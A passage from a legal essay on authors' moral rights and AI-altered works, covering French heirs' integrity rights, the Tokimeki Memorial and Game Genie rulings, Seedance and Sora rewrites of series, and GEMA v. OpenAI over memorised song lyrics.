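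Heirs have far more power in France. If the Sphere's version were shown in Paris, the families of Fleming, the three credited screenwriters and the songwriters Harold Arlen and Yip Harburg could object to the cuts and the added images, as Huston's heirs did to the colouring of his film. King Vidor directed most of the Kansas scenes after Fleming left for *Gone with the Wind*, but he received no credit, so his heirs would have to prove his part before they could object to the added images of Uncle Henry in the farmhouse.

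Heirs can disagree with one another or with the author. Welles left his unfinished films to his companion, Oja Kodar, while most of the rest went to his wife and then to their daughter Beatrice. Quarrels over rights helped delay *The Other Side of the Wind* for decades. In 1998 the Cannes festival cancelled the premiere of Murch's *Touch of Evil* after Beatrice threatened to sue because nobody had consulted her, although Murch's version followed her father's written instructions. She had herself supervised a 1992 restoration of his *Othello* that re-recorded the music, to the dismay of some Welles scholars.

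French courts expect heirs to use the right as the author would have wished, and the Code lets a judge intervene when heirs plainly abuse their control over unpublished work. These limits help only when the author left clear evidence and someone is willing to go to court. A company that wants to alter a dead director's film will ask whichever heir is easiest to find, and that heir may well agree if asked politely. Beatrice Welles's change of attitude to Fable is an example.

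In the United States, the families of dead actors have more legal rights to rely on than the families of directors. California protects a dead performer's voice and likeness for 70 years, and since 2025 it has specifically required consent for digital replicas in films. Cotten died in 1994, so his estate could use that law against Fable, although an exception for scholarship might cover a genuinely academic screening. Nevada, where the Sphere stands, protects likenesses for only 50 years after death, so Garland's right ended in 2019, while that of Ray Bolger, who played the Scarecrow, lasts until 2037. Warner would in any case cite the actors' MGM contracts.

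### David Fincher changes his own film

These problems of proof do not arise when a living director makes the change himself. David Fincher supervised a high-resolution restoration of his 1995 thriller *Se7en*, released in January 2025. According to Landymore (2026), in *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*, he used generative AI to tidy the composition of shots that he now considered sloppy. *If There's Generative AI in 'The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth'* (2026), a summary on gen-ai.news, reports instead that he used it to bring the picture closer to the look of the original print. Both may be true of different shots, but the first is an alteration and the second is closer to ordinary restoration.

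Fincher had told an audience at the Tribeca festival in 2024 that he was willing to correct flaws but would not replace everyone's guns with flashlights. He was alluding to Steven Spielberg, who in 2002 digitally swapped the federal agents' guns in *E.T.* for walkie-talkies and later said he regretted it.

A director cannot infringe his own right of integrity, so any objection has to come from his collaborators. In France, under the 2021 reading of Article L.121-5, the screenwriter, Andrew Kevin Walker, could insist on being asked, but he would struggle to show that a tidier frame harmed his script. The cinematographer, Darius Khondji, is the most affected because he composed those shots with Fincher. French law does not presume that a cinematographer is a co-author, so Khondji would first have to prove a creative contribution of his own. German courts have been more willing to recognise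 cinematographers as co-authors, including the cinematographer of *Das Boot*. In India and the United States, the studio's permission would be enough. Nobody on the film seems to have complained.

Audiences have no moral right in a film, though some feel they should. George Lucas told Congress in 1988 that people who altered works of art for profit were barbarians, then spent years revising *Star Wars* and kept the 1977 version out of circulation. He had the right to do both, and many viewers never forgave him. Continued access to the earlier version protects audiences best, and older discs of *Se7en* still provide it. Disclosure also matters. Strange (2026), in *Did David Fincher’s AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint*, says he cares less about spotting AI in Fincher's new film, *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, than about directors saying whether and how they used it.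 That film is legally different because Fincher used AI while making it, so there was no finished work to alter. But the same standard of disclosure suits a restoration, where viewers have even less reason to suspect that anything has changed.

The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn't "Hurting Cinema"* (2026) reports his defence of the digital alterations in his new film, and he told the Los Angeles Times that since AI exists, film-makers might as well use it. Euronews' *Guillermo del Toro* (2026) reports that del Toro took the opposite position in July 2026, promising "absolutely no goddamn AI" in the restoration of *Pan's Labyrinth*. Such statements could matter after both men have died. Del Toro's heirs would have good evidence of his wishes if a studio wanted to extend his frames with software, whereas Fincher's heirs would have to explain why he would have objected. They might also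 have to choose between defending the *Se7en* he finished in 1995 and the version he corrected 30 years later.

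## Tokimeki Memorial and Game Genie: liability for selling a tool that changes a work

Eros chose the new ending of *Raanjhanaa* and released it to all viewers. When viewers make their own changes, the author's most practical target may be the company that supplied the tool. Courts considered similar claims long before AI video, in two disputes over products that helped people cheat at video games. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Japan held the seller of a memory card liable because the card changed the story of *Tokimeki Memorial*. In 1992 an American appeals court had let a toy company keep selling the Game Genie, a rather similar device.

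### A love story that depends on numbers

*Tokimeki Memorial* is a dating game that the Japanese company Konami first released in 1994. The player controls a boy at a fictional high school, and the story runs from his first day in April 1995 to his graduation on 1 March 1998. He hopes that the girl he likes will confess her love to him on graduation day.

The program gives the hero nine visible scores for qualities such as science, sports, appearance and stress, and three hidden scores for what the girls think of him. According to the Osaka High Court (1999), which heard the case before it reached the Supreme Court, he starts as an ordinary boy with 40 in science, 40 in sports and 5 in willpower. Each week the player chooses how the hero spends his time. Studying raises his academic scores but also his stress, while relaxing lowers both his stress and his appearance score. A girl appears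 only when his scores reach a level that suits her. Shiori Fujisaki, the girl most players want, confesses only if he has at least 130 in humanities, science, arts and sports, has taken her on at least eight dates, and meets several other conditions.

The scores therefore determine which scenes a player sees and how the story ends. In December 1995, Spec Computer began importing the X-Terminator, a memory card that replaced the player's scores. Players normally used a memory card to save a game and continue it later, but this one came with 13 sets of scores already on it. The first 11 gave the hero exceptional scores within a week of his starting school. One of them set everything except stress to 999, and girls who should have appeared much later appeared almost at once. The last two sets moved the game to the final week before graduation, with nearly perfect scores and hidden scores high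 enough to guarantee a confession. No player could reach these scores by playing, because even the best choices raise only a few scores that high.

### Did the card change the story?

Spec Computer argued that a game like this has no fixed story because the player decides what happens. It added that Konami had never disclosed the limits it had in mind and could have programmed the game to reject impossible scores. The Osaka High Court answered that the story has a fixed beginning and develops within a certain range, and that Konami did not have to make the range visible or enforce it in software. The story changes if the hero starts as a genius instead of having to work for his grades.

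The court rejected some of Konami's arguments. Konami claimed protection for the "game balance", meaning the difficulty of raising all the scores together, and for the game's interactivity, but the court held that these were ideas about how a game should work, which copyright does not protect. It also rejected Konami's comparison between the last two sets of scores and showing a film from its final scene because, in its view, the card altered what happened after the new scores took effect, not the years it skipped. On that reasoning, a viewer alters a film by replacing its ending but not by skipping to it.

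The Supreme Court of Japan ended the dispute with *Judgment upon case where the use of memory card* (2001). The court agreed that the scores express the hero's personality, and that the card changed this personality and took the story "beyond the scope originally planned". The card left the game disc unchanged, and every picture on the screen came from Konami's own program. Spec Computer could not have defended itself by pointing out that the original was intact, as companies that offer AI alterations often do.

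### Why private play did not save the seller

Article 20 of Japan's Copyright Act protects authors against any modification "contrary to the author's intention". Like French law, it does not require harm to honour or reputation. Its four exceptions cover changes needed for school use, alterations to buildings, changes that let a program run or run better on a computer, and changes that are unavoidable given the nature of the work and how it is being used. None of them covers private use. Japanese law lets people copy works at home, but that exception limits only economic rights. A player who used the card alone at home therefore infringed Konami's right of integrity.

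Konami could hold the right of integrity because its employees made the game as part of their jobs and it released the game under its own name. It claimed compensation for mental suffering, which is odd for a company, as is Eros's claim to moral rights in *Raanjhanaa*.

The Tokimeki Memorial ruling makes more sense as a rule for businesses that sell the same alteration to many people than as a rule for players. Treating every player who cheats as an infringer seems excessive, and Konami did not sue any players. The ruling is still hard to defend if the right of integrity is meant to protect an author's standing, because nobody thinks less of Konami when a player cheats. A Canadian or Indian court would probably have rejected the claim for that reason.

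The two courts explained the seller's liability differently. The Osaka judges thought the company had itself infringed the right "through those players". The Supreme Court held that the players' use infringed the right and that the seller was liable for the damage under the general law on civil wrongs. The difference affects what an author can ask for, because Japanese lawyers disagree about whether a court can issue an injunction against someone who only helps others infringe.

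### How much the card's single purpose mattered

Much of the Supreme Court's reasoning depends on its description of the card as "intended exclusively" to modify the game. Because the card had no other use, the court could infer that the seller expected customers to alter the game. It could also presume, without hearing from any buyers, that they had done so. It then held that the infringements would not have happened without the seller.

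The court in Tokimeki Memorial did not say that a seller escapes liability if its product has other uses. The memory card had only one purpose, which was very strong evidence of what the seller intended and what the buyers did. The court therefore had no reason to consider what other evidence could show this in a case about a more versatile product.

Spec Computer sold only 522 cards. The Osaka court awarded ¥1 million for the breach of integrity and ¥146,000 for a separate copying claim, together about $10,000, but refused to order an apology in the newspapers. The company had paid ¥1,260 each for 700 cards and charged ¥2,980 each, so it made at most about ¥670,000 before other costs, which was less than even this small award.

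In 1999, the Tokyo High Court rejected a similar integrity claim in *Koei v. Gijutsu*. Koei, the maker of a strategy game about China's Three Kingdoms period, had sued over a program on a disc that came with an unofficial guidebook. A war game has a looser plot than a game about a three-year courtship, which may help explain the different result.

### Game Genie and the family at home

The Game Genie, which Lewis Galoob Toys sold in the United States, fitted between a Nintendo game cartridge and the console. Players entered codes from a book to change up to three features of a game, such as giving a character more lives or letting it float over obstacles. The device intercepted a single byte of data from the cartridge and substituted another. It did not change the cartridge, and its effects were temporary. It worked with more than 150 games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court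 Grants Game Genie’s Wish*.

Nintendo relied on its exclusive right to make derivative works. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Jerome Farris held that the altered game was not a derivative work because it did not contain the original "in some concrete or permanent form". The Game Genie could not produce a picture without a Nintendo cartridge, and nobody bought a Game Genie instead of a game. Farris compared it to a kaleidoscope, which does not create an unlawful work when someone points it at a painting. He distinguished an earlier case about a chip that sped up arcade games, because that chip copied much of the original chip and replaced it, and arcade owners made money from the result.

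Farris also held that Galoob would win even if the altered games were derivative works. Nintendo had accused Galoob only of contributing to its customers' infringement, so he asked whether the customers had infringed. He thought that a family playing at home was making fair use of a game it had paid for. He relied on *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court let Sony sell its Betamax video recorder, and doubted that the result would have changed if Betamax owners had been "viewing denouements before climaxes". Nintendo also had no plans to sell altered versions of its games, so it could not show that it was losing those sales.

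*Sony* also established the American test for tools with more than one use. The seller of a copying device is not liable for its customers' infringements merely because it sold the device, if the device is capable of substantial lawful uses. Galoob did not need this test, since Farris considered the main use of the Game Genie lawful. Spec Computer would have failed it, because its card's only use was unlawful in Japan.

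### What an integrity right would have changed

American law gave the game's designers no right of integrity, and Nintendo's complaint was about copies and sales. Nobody in the Nintendo case therefore had to consider whether making Mario invincible betrayed the designers' intentions.

Under a rule like Japan's Article 20, Galoob could not have relied on the fact that people played at home. Its case would have depended on whether extra lives altered the games, and Galoob could have argued that they changed the difficulty but not the story or any character's personality. Under the weaker right in Article 6bis, Galoob would probably still have won, because players who type in a cheat code don't blame the designers for the result. The lack of an integrity right therefore explains only part of the difference between the two rulings. The rest comes from Japan's decision to protect authors without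 requiring harm.

The protection for home users ends when someone saves an altered game and sells it. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a distributor sold a CD of 300 player-made levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*. The files contained none of the game's artwork and only specified where the program should place it. The Ninth Circuit still held that they infringed, because they were permanent and presented new stories about the same hero, much as a sequel would.

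### Viewers rewrite a finished series

OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 at the end of September 2025. One user put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*, according to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). Copyright owners who objected to such uses could opt out only by asking OpenAI to block specific characters or by flagging individual videos. Directors and writers who had sold their copyright could not opt out. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control, as Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement* reported. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, replied in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that OpenAI, not the studios, was responsible for preventing infringement.

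The Chinese company ByteDance launched a rival model, Seedance 2.0, on 12 February 2026. Within a day, users had rewritten the ending of the Netflix series *Stranger Things*, according to a letter from two American senators (Senator Peter Welch's office, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, 2026). Some fans had believed that a secret last episode would reveal much of the final season to be a vision. LADbible's *Netflix issue cease and desist over 'AI Stranger Things' Conformity Gate videos* reports that Netflix's complaint included AI videos based on this theory.

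In a letter quoted in TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*, Netflix called Seedance a "high-speed piracy engine" that produced unauthorised derivative works, and gave ByteDance three days to respond. Disney, Warner Bros. and Paramount had already complained. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, found no notable lawsuit over the model by March. In August the association and ByteDance signed a memorandum on keeping strong safeguards in ByteDance's video and image models, as Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines*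 (2026) reports. No court has therefore had to decide how far the game cases apply to Seedance.

### How far the game cases fit video models

ByteDance resembles Spec Computer in what it knew and how it earned money. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) advertised the ability to change "characters, actions, and storylines" in existing clips and to continue a clip beyond its end. Netflix alleged that ByteDance's official accounts had promoted videos with *Bridgerton* tags, according to Variety India's *Netflix calls ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 A ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. After the studios' letters, ByteDance also knew which shows users were altering. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the faster version of the model at $0.24 per second. At that rate, the three minutes Eros added to *Raanjhanaa* would cost about $43, not counting failed attempts.

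The comparison is much weaker on the tool's purpose. ByteDance's launch examples include figure skaters and a girl hanging out laundry. *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the ByteDance post that introduced Seedance 2.5 in July, adds school lessons, factory training and simulated bad weather for testing self-driving cars. The post also advertises changes to "plot elements" in chosen seconds of a clip, but given these other uses, a court could not presume that a typical customer uses the model to alter someone else's film.

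The output also doesn't have to contain the original work. The memory card and the Game Genie worked only with the original game. A Seedance user can upload a clip and ask for a different continuation, which is fairly close to what the card did, but can also describe an ending in words and have the model generate every frame. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* reports that ByteDance blocked uploads showing realistic human faces at launch, so many alternate endings for live-action series were probably made without the original footage.

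It is doubtful whether such a clip modifies the series at all. The French courts treated the unauthorised sequels to *Les Misérables* as adaptations, and the Osaka court refused to protect mere ideas. A clip that takes only the premise of *Stranger Things* should be safe under either approach. A clip that shows the series' recognisable characters gives Netflix a copyright claim, as *Micro Star* suggests, but the writers' integrity claim would be weaker than against a re-edited episode. That claim is stronger if somebody passes the clip off as the real finale, because viewers may then judge the writers by it.

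ByteDance's position is worse than the game companies' in two other ways. Players altered their games at home, whereas the Seedance clips drew millions of views, so the American defence of private enjoyment does not apply to them. ByteDance also runs the model on its own computers and so produces the altered pictures itself. An author might therefore accuse it of infringing directly, without relying on what its customers did. The German case *GEMA v. OpenAI* tested this approach with song lyrics.

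### An app built only to change endings

A company might sell an app that only gives films new endings. Under the Japanese ruling, it would have to pay damages for the resulting infringements if it supplied the app for altering works against their authors' wishes and expected customers to use it that way. This would be true even if customers watched the results at home. In Japan a film's authors are normally the director and others who shaped it as a whole, even when the studio owns the economic rights. A director could therefore sue, and the studio's permission would not be a complete defence.

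The company could reply that Spec Computer's card worked with only one game, while its own app also accepts home videos and films whose directors don't object to the changes. That argument would be reasonable if the app takes whatever the customer uploads, but weak if it advertises happy endings for a list of famous tragedies.

Under *Galoob*, the app would be lawful if customers used it privately on films they had paid for, kept no permanent altered copy and still needed the original. An app that generated the ending during playback and then discarded it might qualify. Most such apps would save a file, so the company would have to rely on fair use, which would be harder to establish than it was for Galoob. Nintendo lost partly because it had no plans to sell altered games. But Eros already sells an altered film, and in December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI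 for videos made by users, so a studio could now point to a market that the app was damaging. The exemption for home film filters would not protect the company from a lawsuit, though only the studio could bring one.

### A general video model

The reasoning in *Tokimeki Memorial* would not make a company liable merely for offering a general model. An author would need evidence about particular altered works and proof that the company intended or knowingly assisted the changes. Later Japanese rulings on versatile tools take a similar approach. In 2011 the Supreme Court acquitted the developer of the file-sharing program Winny of aiding copyright crimes, because he had not known and accepted that it was highly likely to be widely used for infringement. In November 2025 the Tokyo District Court held Cloudflare, whose network delivers all kinds of websites, liable for serving manga piracy sites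 (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2026).

A Japanese director who finds altered versions of a film on such a service should therefore write to the company, identify the clips and say that the alterations are contrary to the director's intention. A studio's letter about copyright may not be enough, because the company would not learn from it that the author objects.

Under *Galoob*, if the user's alteration is lawful, the model's supplier has not contributed to any infringement. If the user publishes an infringing ending, the *Sony* test still protects a supplier whose product has substantial lawful uses, unless the supplier encouraged the infringement (*MGM v. Grokster*, 2005). In 2026, in a case about the internet provider Cox, the Supreme Court confirmed that the supplier must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers will infringe is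 not enough. Netflix's allegation about the *Bridgerton* tags would matter a great deal under this rule. ByteDance's advertisements for changing storylines would matter somewhat less, since people also edit their own videos.

The memorandum is the main restraint on Seedance for now. Its safeguards may prevent altered versions of some writers' and directors' work, but ByteDance negotiated them with the studios, and they protect what the studios own. If Netflix sold its subscribers a tool for choosing their own endings, the memorandum would give the creators of *Stranger Things* no way to object.

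## GEMA v. OpenAI: claims against the company that runs the model

Galoob sold the Game Genie for players to use at home, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so it plays a much larger part in producing an altered text. In November 2025 a German court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, often with invented lines mixed in. GEMA, which represents songwriters, had also complained that the mistakes distorted the lyrics, but the court did not decide that point. No court seems to have upheld an integrity claim against the operator of a general AI model yet.

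### Nine songs and some simple questions

GEMA is the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers. It sued two OpenAI companies, one in Dublin and one in the United States, over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" ("Men"), Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" ("Above the Clouds") and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" ("Breathless"). The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025, and its reasons appear in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

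GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song, its author, its chorus and its verses. They used GPT-4, and custom GPT-4o chatbots with web search switched off. Some answers were largely correct, while others surrounded a few correct lines with invented ones. ChatGPT gave the chorus of "36 Grad" ("36 Degrees") word for word but made up the first verse.

OpenAI accepted that its training data had included the lyrics, but denied that the models stored them. It said that a model learns patterns from all its data and then produces likely sequences of words. It also accused GEMA's lawyers of provoking the answers by testing their questions repeatedly and telling the custom chatbots that they were experts on lyrics. To show how easily a user can steer a chatbot, OpenAI submitted 13 riddles whose combined answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges thought this example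 helped GEMA, because GEMA had asked plain questions rather than riddles.

The judges concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, because the texts were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by chance. They held that memorising a lyric counts as copying, even if nobody can point to the place in the model that contains it. An MP3 file likewise counts as a copy, although it discards part of the recording. The European exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI, because it covers copies that a developer makes to prepare works for analysis. The memorised lyrics stayed in the models and served no further analysis.

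A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a judge in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. The Munich finding is convincing on the evidence in that case, since it is hard to say that a model holds only a pattern of a chorus when it reproduces all 25 words in answer to a simple question. But popular lyrics appear on many websites, and a model is less likely to memorise a long film that appears only once in its training data.

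### Why the judges blamed the company

OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy, because the user's question starts the process and determines the answer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted a similar argument about online radio recorders, where the service supplies only the equipment and the user decides what to record.

The Munich judges held that ChatGPT was different because OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the users' questions supplied none of the words in the answers. They also refused to treat OpenAI like a platform that hosts other people's uploads. European law makes such a platform directly liable only if it meets further conditions, such as playing a central and deliberate part in the infringement. The judges thought OpenAI would meet those conditions anyway, because it had known about memorisation since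 at least 2021, when researchers extracted more than 600 passages of training data from its earlier model GPT-2.

The court accepted that a user who provokes an output might be responsible for it instead of the company. This limits how far the ruling applies to films. A user who asks for the lyrics of "Männer" wants the real words, so any alteration comes from the software, whereas a user who uploads *Raanjhanaa* and asks for Kundan to survive supplies both the film and the idea for the change.

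The court banned OpenAI from copying the nine lyrics in its models or its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, in an amount still to be set. The judges refused its request for six months to comply, because GEMA had sent it a formal warning in November 2024 and OpenAI had said it needed only six months to train a new model.

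### What happened to the claims about altered lyrics

Section 14 of the German Copyright Act protects authors against distortions that could endanger their legitimate interests in a work. GEMA argued that OpenAI had caused such distortions by design, because its software adds some randomness to the choice of words. GEMA also argued that users can share a chat through a public link, and that people treat ChatGPT as a reference work and so believe the lyricists wrote the invented lines.

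In late 2024 each of the lyricists signed an agreement that allowed GEMA to sue in its own name over distortions by AI systems. OpenAI argued that moral rights are too personal for someone else to enforce, but the judges accepted the agreements because they were specific and the lyricists had signed them for this dispute. Individual authors could use the same method to share the cost of suing a large company.

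The judges had already banned the altered versions for infringing economic rights, so they did not decide whether the lyrics had been distorted. GEMA had also acquired the exclusive right to license the lyrics for use in AI. A film director who has sold the economic rights to a studio could not rely on them, so a court would have to decide whether the film had been distorted.

GEMA separately asked the court to stop OpenAI from crediting the altered texts to the lyricists, but the judges dismissed this claim. In two of the answers, ChatGPT had credited the bands that performed the songs, not the lyricists, so the request did not cover them. For the other answers, GEMA relied on the general right of personality, which protects people from having someone else's work attributed to them. The Federal Court of Justice discussed that protection in a case about paintings with the forged signature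 of the artist Emil Nolde. The judges thought ChatGPT's versions were still recognisably the lyricists' work, which made them a matter for section 14. They also thought the false credit affected only the lyricists' professional lives, and not seriously enough to breach the right.

GEMA also relied on the moral right to credit. That claim failed because OpenAI could no longer use the altered lyrics, with or without a credit. But the judges said an author may need a separate ban on the credit when a licence requires the author to accept the altered work. Many film directors are in that position. In Germany they could cite this passage to have their names removed from an AI-made version, though the version would remain on sale.

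OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), which thinks the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the AI music company Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the Suno case concerned six songs, again including "Atemlos". According to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026), Suno must pay damages, but the court has not set the amount and the judgment is not final.

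### India's interim ruling on ChatGPT

ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court for copying its articles to train the models. It also complained that ChatGPT reproduced or misattributed its reporting, according to LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*. The court took a different view of ChatGPT from the one in GEMA, and on 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused an injunction while the case continues.

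Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that Bansal treated OpenAI's temporary storage of the articles as copying, but provisionally held that section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act protected it as fair dealing. IP Helpdesk's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises this as a finding that the training did not infringe copyright. That is accurate but incomplete, since Bansal recorded that his findings have no bearing on the final outcome.

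According to exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI*, Bansal also found no substantial similarity between ChatGPT's answers and ANI's articles, and thought that ANI had failed to show memorisation or harm to its market. LiveLaw's title suggests that the disputed answers came from web searches rather than the model's memory. If so, the two cases differ partly because GEMA's lawyers switched web search off. Doing the same would help an author collect evidence of memorisation.

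An integrity claim would not depend on memorisation, though. If ChatGPT gives readers a garbled version of a poem, the poet's complaint is the same whether the software memorised the text or took it from a website. Fair dealing may not be a defence, because section 52 lists acts that do not infringe copyright, while section 57 gives authors moral rights independently of copyright. ANI's case did not test this argument.

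OpenAI's location did not prevent Bansal from considering the claims. *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), by the law firm AZB & Partners, describes his order as the first by an Indian court to examine how territorial jurisdiction applies to cross-border AI training.

### Quick orders for famous faces

Indian performers have had more success against AI companies than authors have, mostly by relying on personality rights. In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures* (2024), the singer sued the operators of tools that could turn any voice into his. Justice R.I. Chagla granted a temporary order against them that July, before hearing their side. He held that merely offering such a tool without the celebrity's permission violates personality rights. He left open Singh's moral-rights claim under section 38B. That claim might have failed because the tools, like the planned clone of Alain Dorval's voice,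 altered no recorded performance.

The Delhi High Court has granted similar orders to film stars. In September 2025, for example, it gave Google and others 72 hours from receiving notice to remove listed pages that misused the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's name and face.

*Khushi Kapoor versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2026), in the Delhi High Court, shows how such a suit begins. Kapoor, a young Hindi film actor, complained of obscene AI-made images and videos, fake accounts, posters and chatbots that imitated her. She sued unidentified defendants, whom Indian lawyers call "Ashok Kumar", along with Meta, Google, X, Pinterest, Reddit, the Hong Kong image generator SeaArt and the American chatbot company JanitorAI. She also added two government departments to the suit so that they could help carry out any orders.

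On 12 August 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh excused her from trying mediation first, because she was seeking urgent relief, and from giving the departments the usual two months' notice. Kapoor also relied on section 38B, but most of her complaints concerned images and chatbots that did not alter any of her recorded performances, so personality rights fit them much better.

These suits move quickly because the judge has little to decide at the start. A famous actor can prove her identity with photographs, and the judge can see at a glance that a page uses her face. She doesn't have to show that she created anything or, usually, that the use damaged her reputation. Before a judge can act, a screenwriter must prove authorship, produce the original, explain why the new version distorts it and show harm to honour or reputation. The studio may also produce a contract that permits the change.

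No Indian court seems to have applied section 57 to an AI output, so an author's lawyer has no recent order to use as a model. Personality rights do not solve this problem for the writer or director, because an AI-made ending uses the actors' faces, not theirs. A director could object to the use of their name, but a studio would reply that it is only stating who directed the original film.

Speed is also risky, because a judge who acts before hearing the other side may remove satire or criticism along with fakes. Justice Bansal was more careful in *Digital Collectibles v. Galactus* (2023), when he refused to stop a fantasy cricket company from using players' names and images and stressed that personality rights must leave room for free expression. Authors should want a faster route for clear cases, but the judge would still need to compare the original with the altered version.

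### The steps of a claim against an AI company

An author who wants to sue a model provider or deployer over a distorted work has to establish each of the following:

1. **A recognisable work in the output.** The Munich court protected a 15-word passage of "Männer" even though ChatGPT had surrounded it with invented lines. The output must also differ from the original, because a faithful copy distorts nothing. If it differs too much, it is a new work and the author has no claim.
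2. **A claimant who counts as the author.** Lyricists and novelists normally do. For films the answer depends on the country, as Aanand L. Rai's position in India shows.
3. **Harm, where the law requires it.** Indian and German authors must show at least a risk of it, while French authors need not. The author should keep evidence of any credit the AI system gave and of how many people saw the result.
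4. **A responsible party.** The more the company decides about the change, the stronger the claim against it.
5. **A court with power over the company.** The Munich court could hear the case against the Irish company under a European rule that lets victims sue where the harm occurs, and against the American one under a similar German rule. It applied German law because GEMA wanted protection in Germany. French courts likewise protect foreign directors when someone exploits their films in France. Winning is less useful if the company has no staff or assets in the country.
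6. **An order the company can carry out.** A studio can withdraw a film, but a provider may not be able to remove a work from a trained model.

### A studio using a licensed model

In this case the responsible party is usually obvious. A studio that licenses a video model, chooses a new ending and releases the film has made the change itself, as Eros did. The provider supplied a general tool and may never have seen the film. The provider's position is different if it alters the film to order, for example by dubbing it and redrawing the actors' lips, because it then chooses many of the details.

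The studio's permission protects the provider from economic rights claims, but not necessarily from moral rights claims. A French director could sue both the studio and the provider. Suing the provider might make sense if the studio were bankrupt or had no presence in France, but otherwise the director would gain little from it.

The director's main difficulties are authorship and harm. In India or the United States, the claim normally fails on authorship. German law recognises the director as an author but lets a film's authors object only to gross distortions. Michael Ende, who wrote *The Neverending Story*, sued in Germany over the 1984 film of his novel and lost. Reversing the ending of a tragedy is more likely to count as gross than trimming a scene. If the author wins, the court can simply order the studio to stop showing the new version.

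### A hosted editor where users upload films

If a company runs a website where users upload a film, describe a change and download the result, the Munich ruling helps the film's author less than it first appears to. The company did not need to train its model on the film, because the user supplied it with the instruction. The company would compare its service to the radio recorder.

The author's best answer to the comparison with a recorder is that a recorder adds nothing to the broadcast. If a user types "let her live", the company's model has to invent the hospital room, the heroine's expression and the music. The Munich judges gave weight to the fact that the models had generated the specific content of the answers. An author could argue that the user chose to change the ending but the company's software determined what the new one looks like. This argument seems sound if the instruction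 is vague, but it is weak if the user supplies a detailed storyboard and the software follows it.

The company's legal position would also be weaker if it advertised the site as a way to rewrite famous films, as the *Tokimeki Memorial* ruling suggests, or kept a distorted clip online after the author reported it.

Harm is easier to prove if the site has a public gallery or gives each clip a link that anyone can open. The author would then want the company to remove the clip, block identical uploads and reveal who made it.

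### A downloadable model that no company operates

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that people can run it on their own computers. When a user does this, no company processes the request, so the developer cannot block it, see the altered film or switch the model off.

If the model has memorised a work, the Munich court's reasoning gives the copyright owner a claim over each copy of the model, including the one on a website that offers it for download. The London ruling on Stable Diffusion, itself a downloadable model, supports the opposite conclusion. Neither ruling helps much with integrity claims. Even if the weights contain a memorised lyric, nobody sees a distorted version until someone runs the model, and a user who alters a film will usually supply the original.

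That leaves the user who publishes the altered film, if the author can find them, and whoever supplied the tool. A developer who releases a general model has probably not infringed anyone's right of integrity. But people often publish small add-ons that teach a model one actor's face or the look of one series. The maker of an add-on for rewriting a particular series is much more like Spec Computer, which sold the memory card in *Tokimeki Memorial*. The author could sue the maker and ask the download site to remove the file, but could not recover copies people had already saved.

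### Pastiche after the Kraftwerk ruling

A user or company might also defend an altered work as a pastiche. The leading case is *Pelham II*, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what counts as a pastiche on 14 April 2026. The dispute began after the producer Moses Pelham used a two-second rhythm sample from a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk in a 1997 song. The CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), describes the pastiche exception as a way to balance copyright against the freedom of the arts.

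The pastiche exception does not cover every creative reuse, according to the law firm Simkins' article *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026). A pastiche must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and use characteristic elements of that work in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it, such as a tribute, a stylistic imitation, humour or criticism. IRIS Merlin's *CJEU* adds that the test is objective, so the maker need not have intended a pastiche as long as someone who knows the earlier work can recognise it as one.

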